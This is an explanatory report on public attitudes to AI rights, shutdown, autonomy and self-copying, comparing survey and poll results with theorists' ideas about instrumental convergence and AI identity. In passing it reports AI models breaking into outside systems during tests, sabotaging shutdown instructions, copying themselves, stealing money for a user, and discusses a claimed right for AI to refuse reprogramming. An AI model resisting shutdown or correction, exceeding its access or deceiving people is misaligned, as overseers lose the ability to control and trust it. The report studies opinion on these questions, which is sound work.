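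Participants also judged 21 reasons for granting robots rights. On average, they found reasons about feelings and conscience more convincing (4.62) than reasons about thinking and other abilities (3.73). Oddly, the reason that robots can make decisions and act on their own grouped with pain, pleasure and love instead of with language and memory. This is consistent with the Corion pilot studies, in which people's ideas of autonomy and sentience overlapped. The list did not include a robot trying to preserve itself, so the survey did not test whether people accept the philosophical argument that self-preservation earns moral consideration.

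### Rights for an AI that can feel

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*. They asked 1,270 people online about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots. Respondents mostly opposed the rights, but they supported protection from cruel treatment. They became more favourable after reading about non-human entities that already have rights, or corrections of common misconceptions about the idea. Many people have probably not thought much about robot rights before a survey, so the results may depend heavily on what they read first in the survey.

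Better figures for the American public come from the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with samples matched to the census. In the 2021 wave, 75 per cent of people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48 per cent agreed that they belong in the moral circle, meaning the beings whose interests count morally (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). According to the Sentience Institute, 37 per cent supported legal rights, whereas users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted about 15 per cent. The 2023 figures were similar, at 71 per cent for respect and 38 per cent for legal rights.

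These percentages leave out people with no opinion, who made up about 18 per cent of respondents on average across the set of statements that includes the one on legal rights. If that statement was typical, only about 30 per cent of all respondents supported legal rights in 2021.

The statements are also about sentient AIs, and in 2021, 35 per cent of Americans said that AI could ever be sentient. Many respondents were therefore describing how to treat a machine they doubted anyone could build. Someone could agree that a sentient AI deserves legal rights and still think that today's chatbots deserve none. "Legal rights" is also vague, since it could mean a ban on torture or the full set of freedoms that de Graaf and colleagues listed.

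No AIMS statement covers switching off, deleting or copying an AI. The closest statements are that it is wrong to damage or reprogram a sentient AI without its consent. Pauketat and colleagues report that people showed less support for protecting AIs from reprogramming than for safeguards on research that might affect AI well-being. A right to refuse reprogramming would let an AI protect its present goals, so it concerns self-government as well as welfare.

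Most respondents also agreed that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the answers about respect, because only the statement about respect was limited to sentient AIs, and people can believe in treating a subordinate well. But subservience is hard to combine with a right to decide for oneself, so the high figure for respect is poor evidence that Americans would let an AI make its own decisions.

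In late 2024, the latest wave with published results, 66 per cent of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021 and 62 per cent in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Such a ban would keep the question of rights from arising. It could appeal both to people who want to spare machines from suffering and to those who want to protect humans from machines. In 2021, caution about these technologies was not correlated with moral consideration for sentient AIs, so support for a ban shouldn't be counted as either sympathy or hostility. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat 2026) mentions a 2025 wave but gives no results from it.

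In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questions to a second sample, recruited from Prolific. Only 57 per cent of that sample supported the ban, and their moral concern for AIs was lower than in the first sample. Adjusting for factors such as age, income and politics did not reliably remove these differences. De Graaf and colleagues recruited all their participants from Prolific or a similar website, so their averages could differ noticeably from those of the general public.

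Surveys about legal rights have had similar results. According to the editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Martínez and Winter found that only about a third of American adults were likely to support legal personhood and standing (the ability to bring a case in court) for sentient AI. Their report on the study, *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, notes that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally found only minority support for any legal rights for robots.

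Experts expect that, for digital minds (computers with subjective experience), basic protection from harm will remain more popular than wider civil rights. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median forecasts were that 50 per cent of citizens would favour this protection and 30 per cent would favour the wider rights. Individual forecasts varied widely.

### Switching off a robot that objects

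People may treat a machine differently when it is in front of them. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, some people left the robot Nao running after it begged them not to switch it off. They might have had several reasons for this other than believing it had a right to continue.

Respect for property is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter had given permission and switching off a robot doesn't normally damage it. Attachment doesn't explain much either, since participants had only just met the robot.

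Surprise may explain why people hesitated to switch the robot off, but it explains less well why some never did, since surprise wears off. Still, a person who doesn't know what to make of a pleading robot may find it easiest to do nothing, especially when switching it off is optional.

Participants said that they pitied the robot or were reluctant to act against its will, and these reasons suggest two different concerns. Someone who pities the robot assumes that it can feel bad, while someone who defers to its will treats the decision as the robot's to make. The second concern is closer to the right to self-decision in the survey by de Graaf and colleagues. However, participants gave these reasons afterwards, and some may have been trying to explain a hesitation they did not fully understand.

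Leaving Nao on also commits a person to much less than supporting a right does. A parent can let a child stay up late without accepting that children have a right to choose their bedtime. Despite Nao's plea, most participants probably assumed that someone could restart it. The survey item is about indefinite termination, which is more serious, and the right would bind every robot owner permanently.

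### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Users campaigned again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February.

Surprise may have contributed to the first protest, because OpenAI removed the model without notice. Surprise explains less of the second, since OpenAI gave users about two weeks' warning and they had already lost the model once.

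Property matters differently here than it does for a robot. OpenAI owns GPT-4o, so respect for property would favour letting the company withdraw it. But some users had paid for a subscription and built their work around the model, and they could object to losing it as they would any other useful software, without holding any belief about the machine's interests.

Attachment is a more obvious motive, as many users described the model as a friend or companion. People can be attached to something without thinking it has rights, as they might be to a childhood home. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a poll of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, a group likely to include some who were attached to a chatbot. Of these, 38 per cent thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8 per cent thought advanced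 AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and 34 per cent thought no AI should have legal rights, however capable. The poll had no question about retiring a model.

To separate attachment from concern for the model, pollsters could ask campaigners how they would feel if OpenAI kept GPT-4o running for researchers but never let the public talk to it again. This should at least somewhat reassure people worried about the model's survival, but it would do nothing for those who missed their companion. Something similar happened in August 2025, when GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT but software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. The protests continued, which suggests that access mattered a great deal to many campaigners, although some may not have known that the model was still running.

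The campaigners were also unusual. OpenAI said in January 2026 that about 0.1 per cent of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The figure understates the model's appeal, since people using the free version could not choose it, but it still means that a loud online protest is weak evidence of what most users think.

Suppose OpenAI had offered the campaigners an exact copy of GPT-4o under a new name, with the same manner and the same memories of each user. A campaigner who wanted their companion back would probably accept it, but one who believed that shutting down the original would end a life might not, even if they could never tell the two apart in conversation.

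## How worried is the public about AI acting on its own?

Most Americans worry that AI will harm people by acting on its own, but they worry more about what people will do with it. In autumn 2026, pollsters reported that between a third and nearly three quarters of the public saw AI as a danger to human survival. Much of the difference between their figures comes from how pollsters worded the questions and which answers they added together.

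The polling took place at an unusual time. Over the summer, AI companies had disclosed that some of their models broke into real computer systems during tests, and in September, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone.

### Three figures for one fear

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published on 21 October, according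 to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Politico | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
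| ABC News | The risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% high |

The share of people giving the strongest answers varies much less between polls than the headline figures do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent were very concerned. In Politico's, 37 per cent thought the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain, and in ABC's, 33 per cent called the risk high. The two larger headline figures also include everyone who chose a milder answer, "somewhat concerned" or "moderate risk".

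This doesn't show that the same third of the public produced all three results, because people can be very concerned about a risk they think is unlikely. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Since 5 per cent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, she might well be very concerned, and she might call the risk moderate, but she probably wouldn't call it high. She would then be counted in the alarming figures from Quinnipiac and Politico but not in ABC's.

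Small differences in wording also change what an answer means. A statement with Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" is easy to agree with, since almost anything could potentially happen. News reports of the Politico poll differ in how they paraphrase its most extreme answer. The Blaze reports that 17 per cent believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that they are "almost certain" it could. These beliefs are very different, because someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to.

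ABC's respondents also judged extinction alongside several other risks. Of these respondents, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction may have seemed remote compared with dangers already in the news, and some respondents may have kept "high" for the dangers they thought most likely.

An earlier poll suggests that these beliefs may not matter much to the people who hold them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, leaving about 2 per cent who did both. So only about 7 per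 cent of those who thought extinction likely named AI, barely more than the 6 per cent among all voters.

A voter who can name only two issues may reasonably choose the cost of living because it affects them this month, or leave out AI because they think no politician can do anything about it. But many of these voters may never have considered the question before and picked an answer that sounded about right.

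### People using AI, or AI by itself?

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers worried them more, and 52 per cent chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm.

The 73 per cent figure therefore can't measure how many people fear a machine acting alone. Only 33 per cent of Americans chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40 per cent were concerned about human survival without choosing them. Some of these people may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

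When a poll makes people choose between fearing autonomous AI and fearing people who misuse AI, someone terrified of both has to pick one. If they pick misuse, they are counted the same as someone who thinks autonomous AI is harmless. CBS News and YouGov avoided this problem by asking about each fear separately, in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm. Quinnipiac's poll found the same order, but its 33 per cent could not have shown that most people fear autonomous AI.

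The two dangers are also hard to separate. In the experiment about the hacked bank, a user asked an AI to make money quickly and the AI chose to steal it. A respondent who imagined a case like this could reasonably count it as either danger.

People can also lose control by becoming dependent on AI, as when a driver can no longer find the way without a navigation app. In the ABC News poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people will become unable to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Even an AI that only answers questions could cause this dependence.

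### Everyone wants an off switch

People agree most on questions about keeping AI under control. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his greatest concern was losing his job.

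The clearest question about shutdown comes from a slightly older poll. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." 86 per cent agreed, 6 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent were unsure (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

There is little reason to disagree with the statement, since it mentions no drawbacks and the word "guaranteed" removes doubt about whether the switch would work. Agreeing also doesn't imply any belief about whether AI would try to keep itself running, since people also want off switches on tools that can't resist being turned off, such as table saws. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says the question was prompted partly by tests in which AI models sabotaged shutdown instructions, but the statement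 doesn't mention those tests.

It doesn't describe the switch either. The institute lists several things that researchers have in mind, including controlling the specialised chips that AI needs, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre. Which would work depends partly on whether the system has copied itself, since cutting the power to one building doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. Voters who agreed may have been imagining anything from pulling a plug out of a wall to a worldwide recall of every copy.

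Another of the institute's statements combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Of the voters surveyed, 84 per cent agreed. Someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor it cannot answer accurately.

Support is much less stable when people have to choose between policies. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was required safety measures, including some to stop AI from evading human control, only 21 per cent did. A headline could therefore accurately report either majority support or little support for the same ban.

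### Party and age

The gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the question. In a September poll for the Economist, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was 16 points on the ABC News question about a high risk of extinction, and only 5 points on the question about the off switch.

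Part of the reason is that when 86 per cent of people agree, the parties have little room to differ. Politics probably matters too. President Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, so some of his supporters may have taken a question about how serious the risks are as a question about whether he was right. An off switch is easier to support without taking sides.

The evidence conflicts on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But in the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among the young.

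The institute recruited its voters from panels that people choose to join, whereas Ipsos recruits the panel used for the ABC poll by random sampling, which usually represents the public better. The questions also differed, and the polls were four months apart. It would be unwise to say whether young or old people are more afraid of AI until someone asks both groups the same question in several good samples.

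### Has worry grown?

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and most of those are about AI in general. The longest series is from the Pew Research Center. Knight (2026), in *Pew survey*, reports that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew had already found 52 per cent in 2023.

The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The sharp rise after 2025 returned opinion to about where it was shortly after ChatGPT came out, which is not visible from the last two years alone.

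Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent thought it would, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025. By September the figure was 53 per cent, so the summer's news about AI models breaking into outside systems had no visible effect on this answer. That isn't very surprising, because people could find the news frightening and still expect AI to affect their daily lives mainly through work or school.

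Feelings about AI may have become stronger even where opinions have not changed much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Half were worried, as were 48 per cent of people who used AI every day, so frequent use doesn't seem to reassure people much.

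In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), so this fear was already common three years before the events of 2026. Politico's figure of 63 per cent is close, but the two polls' questions are too different to show that opinion stayed the same.

### Outside the United States

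All these polls are American, and the results may not hold elsewhere. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe. They found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They warn against applying their findings to other regions, and say the poorer countries of the Global South are starkly underrepresented in the research.

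General optimism about AI is a poor guide to beliefs about autonomy, though. A person in India might be more positive than the average American because they expect AI to improve hospitals and schools, yet want a guaranteed off switch just as much. The smaller studies from other countries don't settle this, because the German experiment with the robot VIVA and the South Korean study of chatbot consciousness both measured reactions to particular machines, and neither used a national sample.

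### Staying on and copying

The autumn poll questions don't cover why an AI would act on its own or whether it would try to keep running. Someone who fears a machine that hates humanity would give the same answer as someone who fears something like Omohundro's chess robot, which causes harm because it pursues a harmless goal too well. The second fear is much closer to what theorists have in mind.

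The closest national question on shutdown is still the one from autumn 2025 about when AI will be able to act to prevent its own shutdown. In the same survey, Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop AI far more capable than humans. Sixty-six per cent said the risk of AI systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason, and 64 per cent said the same of systems improving beyond human intervention. These answers don't show how likely people thought either outcome was.

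People who knew more about current AI were more worried. Among those with high knowledge scores, 77 per cent saw loss of control as a good reason not to develop such systems, compared with 52 per cent of those with low scores. The scoring may explain part of this link. The pollsters counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes these two things has more reason to worry.

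The Program for Public Consultation (2025) wrote a questionnaire that first briefs people on highly autonomous AI that humans could not control, then asks for their views. The briefing makes it clearer what people are responding to, but their answers can't show how many would have thought of such an AI on their own.

No national poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether AI will copy itself. The nearest question comes from a survey of a news site's readers, who don't represent the public. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that 73 per cent of them expected AI to produce other AI beyond human control, and 76 per cent expected advanced AI to develop objectives that humans had not specified. Producing other AI could mean designing a new and better model, which is not self-replication.

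## Where do public beliefs and theory differ, and why?

Theorists who expect AI systems to protect themselves usually argue that a system could do so without feelings, free will or a wish to live. The public seems more inclined to connect independent behaviour with a mind. The evidence for this difference is indirect, because researchers have rarely asked the public the theorists' questions.

| | A common view in theory | Closest measurement of public belief | Not yet measured |
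|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Staying on helps with some other goal | More people credit AI with achieving goals than with having desires | Why people think an AI would resist shutdown |
| Need for a mind | A mind is unnecessary | Most Americans think an AI that can feel would be more dangerous | Whether people think an AI without feelings would try to stay on |
| What continues | Theorists disagree | Some users say their companion died when its model changed | What the wider public would count as the same AI |
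| Autonomy | It comes in degrees | Most Americans say agency requires free will | Whether people see autonomy as all or nothing |

### One survey, two groups

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The public sample was 825 adults from Prolific, chosen to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The 582 researchers had published at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 6 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the topic, so an interest in machine consciousness probably didn't affect who replied.

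The survey defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. Half of each group estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. For the chance that such an AI would exist by 2100, the medians were 60 per cent among the public and 70 per cent among researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25 per cent among the public and 10 per cent among researchers.

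The survey had no questions about an AI staying on, resisting shutdown or copying itself. The researchers also don't represent the theorists well. Someone can publish a paper on image recognition without ever having thought about instrumental convergence, and the researchers weren't asked whether they accepted it.

### A wish to survive, or a means to an end?

Nobody has asked a broad sample to choose between the two explanations for why an AI might keep itself running, but the survey offers indirect evidence. It described eight mental capacities and asked when an AI would be more likely than not to have each one. Among the public, 59 per cent said that AI already had intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Only 14 per cent said that AI could already have and act on desires, preferences and other motives.

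At least 45 per cent of the public must therefore have thought that AI could achieve goals but did not yet have desires. This fits the 2018 surveys, in which people rated AI higher on seeking continued functioning than on having desires, and suggests that many lay people can separate goals from desires, as the theorists' explanation requires. However, some respondents may have reacted only to the word "intelligence", and no survey has tested whether people also see that having a goal can be a reason to stay switched on.

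The public and the researchers disagreed more about the future. Among the public, 27 per cent said AI would never have desires or other motives, compared with 6 per cent of researchers. Someone who believes this, and also believes that only a being with desires would resist being switched off, has no reason to worry that AI will do so. Omohundro's argument, however, is that the chess robot would resist even without desires of that kind.

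### Does it take a mind?

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that words such as "desire", "fear" and "resentment" can be convenient for describing a system that plans and negotiates. But they object that these words make the danger seem to depend on the machine developing human-like hostility, when it could instead come from a badly specified objective.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public (59 per cent) agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. But 38 per cent of the public also agreed that AI with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity, while 24 per cent disagreed.

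The answers about danger don't contradict the theory. Someone can think that having experiences would make an AI more dangerous without thinking that an AI that lacks them is safe. Respondents may also have imagined that an AI with experiences would be more advanced in other ways, and feared its abilities more than its feelings.

Other answers are closer to the theorists' view. Respondents were asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Among the public, 68 per cent said it would need this to work as a therapist and 61 per cent to act as a fair judge, but only 33 per cent said so for running a political campaign and 20 per cent for accumulating vast wealth. Theorists worry about AI systems gaining money and influence, and most of the public apparently think an AI could gain both without feeling anything. The question didn't specify whether a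 person had told the AI to do these tasks.

In the 2018 surveys, by contrast, people who thought an AI sought to continue functioning were also more likely to think it had a mind. But they may associate the two without believing that one requires the other.

### What would continue?

An animal's body and mind normally end together, so there is seldom any doubt about what it is trying to preserve. An AI system has several parts that can end separately. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates that philosophers have proposed for the thing that might have a mind:

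- the trained model, meaning the abstract function that its design and weights define;
- a physical instance, which is a particular piece of hardware running the model;
- a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware;
- a thread, which is one continuing conversation, even if different models take over at different points.

The AI could also be the whole set of copies. Suppose a company runs the same model on one computer in Oslo and another in Madrid. Anna is talking to the Oslo copy and Ben to the Madrid copy. The company then deletes everything in Oslo but keeps Madrid running. The table shows what happens if the company deletes Anna's conversation with the rest, moves it to Madrid first, or moves it to a newer model first.

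| If "the AI" is… | Anna's conversation deleted | Moved to Madrid | Moved to a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Oslo computer running the model | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The trained model | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The model as it runs in Anna's conversation | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| Anna's conversation, whatever model runs it | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| The set of copies | Continues, one fewer | Continues, one fewer | Continues, one fewer |

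Which row is right matters a great deal for an AI whose objective is its own existence, but little for one whose only objective is its task. In Altman's formula, an agent with the first objective scores 1 for every step at which it is "alive". If "alive" means that the Oslo computer is running, the deletion reduces every later score to 0, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it. If it means that at least one copy is running somewhere, the deletion doesn't change the score as long as the Madrid copy keeps running.

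Philosophers haven't settled which thing counts as the AI system either. The hardware is a natural choice for a robot with one computer inside its body, but not for a chatbot, because servers in different cities may handle successive messages in the same conversation and a single chip can handle several conversations at once. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects both the hardware and the trained model in favour of the conversation thread. He rejects the model partly because it stays the same throughout a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts.

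Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that no lasting conversational partner exists, because little except the transcript passes from one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model also draws on stored results from its earlier processing. For example, after reading 101 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama 3 70B predicts the next one using 64,000 separate channels of information from the first 100. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, or one of two related views that give a role to the persona (the character the model adopts). A sceptic could answer that the model can rebuild the stored results from the transcript, so they save time but preserve nothing that the transcript doesn't.

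No survey appears to have asked the general public what must be preserved for an AI to continue existing. The closest evidence comes from people who have lost an AI companion. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users of the companion app Soulmate open-ended questions around the time its developer shut it down. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, but most also saved their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another service. Saving a persona makes most sense if the companion is a character that can outlast its software.

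Many campaigners for GPT-4o took a different view. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the week or so after OpenAI first removed the model. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai found relatively few posts about moving a companion to another service. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag that called for the model's return. People who had happily moved their companion elsewhere had less reason to use it.

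In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analyzed 61,846 posts over eight months and similarly found that users did not necessarily accept a newer version as a replacement. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five things that a model's "I" could refer to, including its weights, a single instance and its "family", which includes later models in the same series. The users' view conflicts with the family definition, under which GPT-4o continues in GPT-5.

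People can also feel that an AI companion is gone while its software is still running. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recounts that users of the app Replika called their companions "hollow" and "lobotomized" when it removed erotic roleplay in February 2023.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that users judge whether an AI is still the same one as a matter of degree, weighing how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves and what they have shared with it. Ru cites an earlier experiment in which an artificial agent moved from one body to another. The agent's memory of past interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but memory alone was not enough to make them feel strongly that it was the same agent. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal on long relationships with robots.

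### Is autonomy all or nothing?

Theorists often treat operational autonomy as a matter of degree, as in the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe. Lay people might see autonomy as something a machine either has or lacks. The Corion pilot studies are slight evidence for this, since participants ranked free will as one of the main parts of autonomy.

Dreksler and colleagues asked a random third of each group which capacities are required for agency. Among the public, 72 per cent said free will is required, compared with 50 per cent of researchers. For self-awareness, the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. Only 45 per cent of the public said agency requires subjective experience, so most people don't seem to think that a machine has to feel to be an agent.

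However, respondents could only tick a capacity or leave it blank, so the format made each requirement all or nothing. Someone who ticked "free will" may think it comes in degrees too. Agency is also not quite the same as autonomy.

Another question was whether developers should program an AI with subjective experience so that it can "act freely and not be under the control of others". A third of the public agreed and half disagreed. Neither answer fits someone who would let an AI book train tickets on its own but not spend large sums, because the only options are complete freedom and none.

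When people think about danger, they may also use a weaker idea of autonomy, one that doesn't require free will. Only 10 per cent of people in this survey thought that AI already had free will, and 35 per cent thought it never would. Yet in the CBS News poll of September 2026, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. The polls are two years apart and sampled different people, but it seems likely that many Americans believe an AI could act on its own without having free will.

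### Why people see human motives in machines

If lay people do explain an AI's behaviour by a wish to live, the cause may be anthropomorphism, the general habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the leading theory of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They predict that people will anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict what something will do, and when they lack social connection.

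All three could apply to an AI that resists shutdown. A chatbot talks, so what people know about humans seems relevant. Resisting an instruction is surprising, so people want an explanation, and the fear of death is one they already understand. A lonely user may also want the machine to care about staying.

Experiments support the claim about prediction. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised devices more when the devices seemed less predictable and when people had an incentive to predict them well. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes brain scans in which thinking about objects activated the same regions as thinking about other people's mental states. It also reports that features such as eyes or a voice can make people think of a human.

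This research explains why people might think a machine wants to live, but it doesn't test whether they think so. Brain scans of people thinking about gadgets can't show what someone believes about an AI's reasons for avoiding shutdown. The theory also predicts large differences between people and situations, so it gives no reason to expect a single public view.

### Stories about machines

Fiction offers ready-made motives for AI systems. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal sorted the themes of 300 fiction and non-fiction works into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear. The hope for a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for a life free of work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. The hope that machines will fulfil people's desires goes with the fear that people will no longer need one another.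 The last pair is the hope of gaining power through AI and the fear that it will rise up against its makers.

The question of control connects each hope about AI to a matching fear. In a lecture, Dihal argues that people can hope for so much from AI only by imagining it with human-like qualities, which would also let it refuse to obey. For example, a robot butler clever enough to run a household could also decide to leave. Theorists have a similar concern about capable machines, but they see a different cause. The imagined butler rejects the goal its owner gave it, whereas Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble because it never stops pursuing its goal.

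Stories may also affect what people think continues when an AI persists. A Royal Society report on AI narratives, based on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, found that the best-known stories tend to give AI a body. The Terminator, for example, dies when someone destroys its body. Viewers who picture AI this way may never consider that a system could lose one computer and keep running on another.

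A survey of books and films shows which ideas are available to the public, but not whether people believe them. Nobody has shown that watching such films makes people think a real AI would want to survive.

### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They gathered 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, then used a computer program and their own judgement to group most of them into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain (about 10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent, including some answers that mentioned the Terminator).

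One type, which Cheng and colleagues call "lifeform", comes close to self-replication. They describe it as something that can propagate itself and grow, possibly beyond human control. It made up only 2 per cent of the answers, and the two examples they print are about a plant using the resources around it and a growing tree of knowledge. Neither mentions copying, so even 2 per cent may overstate how many people had self-replication in mind. But the question was about how AI works, so someone who fears that AI will copy itself could still reasonably answer "a calculator".

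The share of metaphors that described AI as human-like rose by 34 per cent over the period. A language model identified these by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like by this test, although the person may have meant only that AI explains things. People may therefore have come to see AI as more useful for conversation and advice without believing that it has motives of its own.

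### Against a simple contrast

The division between a public that sees a creature that wants to live and experts who see a machine pursuing a goal is not clear-cut. Theorists disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts, and those in the biological tradition that began with autopoiesis connect self-maintenance with mind more closely than many lay people do. Experts also talk about what machines want, as Hinton did when discussing the chatbot that copied itself.

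The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were also divided. Two thirds said that an AI that suffers could exist, and a third said that one could never exist.

Some lay people think about AI in terms of training and rewards. One person in the metaphor study compared it to teaching a dog tricks, where "you show it how to do something and reward it for doing good things". This roughly describes reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems. Another described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding. The researchers picked these answers as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is.

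The same person can also combine both ways of thinking. One of the GPT-4o campaigners asked others not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy".

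## Which instruments measure these attitudes, and what do they ask?

Psychologists who study attitudes to AI often use a published scale instead of writing their own questions, so they can compare their results with other studies. None of the 41 items in four well-known general scales mentions an AI that tries to keep running or copies itself, and only one comes close to describing an AI that acts on its own. More specialised surveys and experiments include better questions about independence.

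### A forerunner about robots

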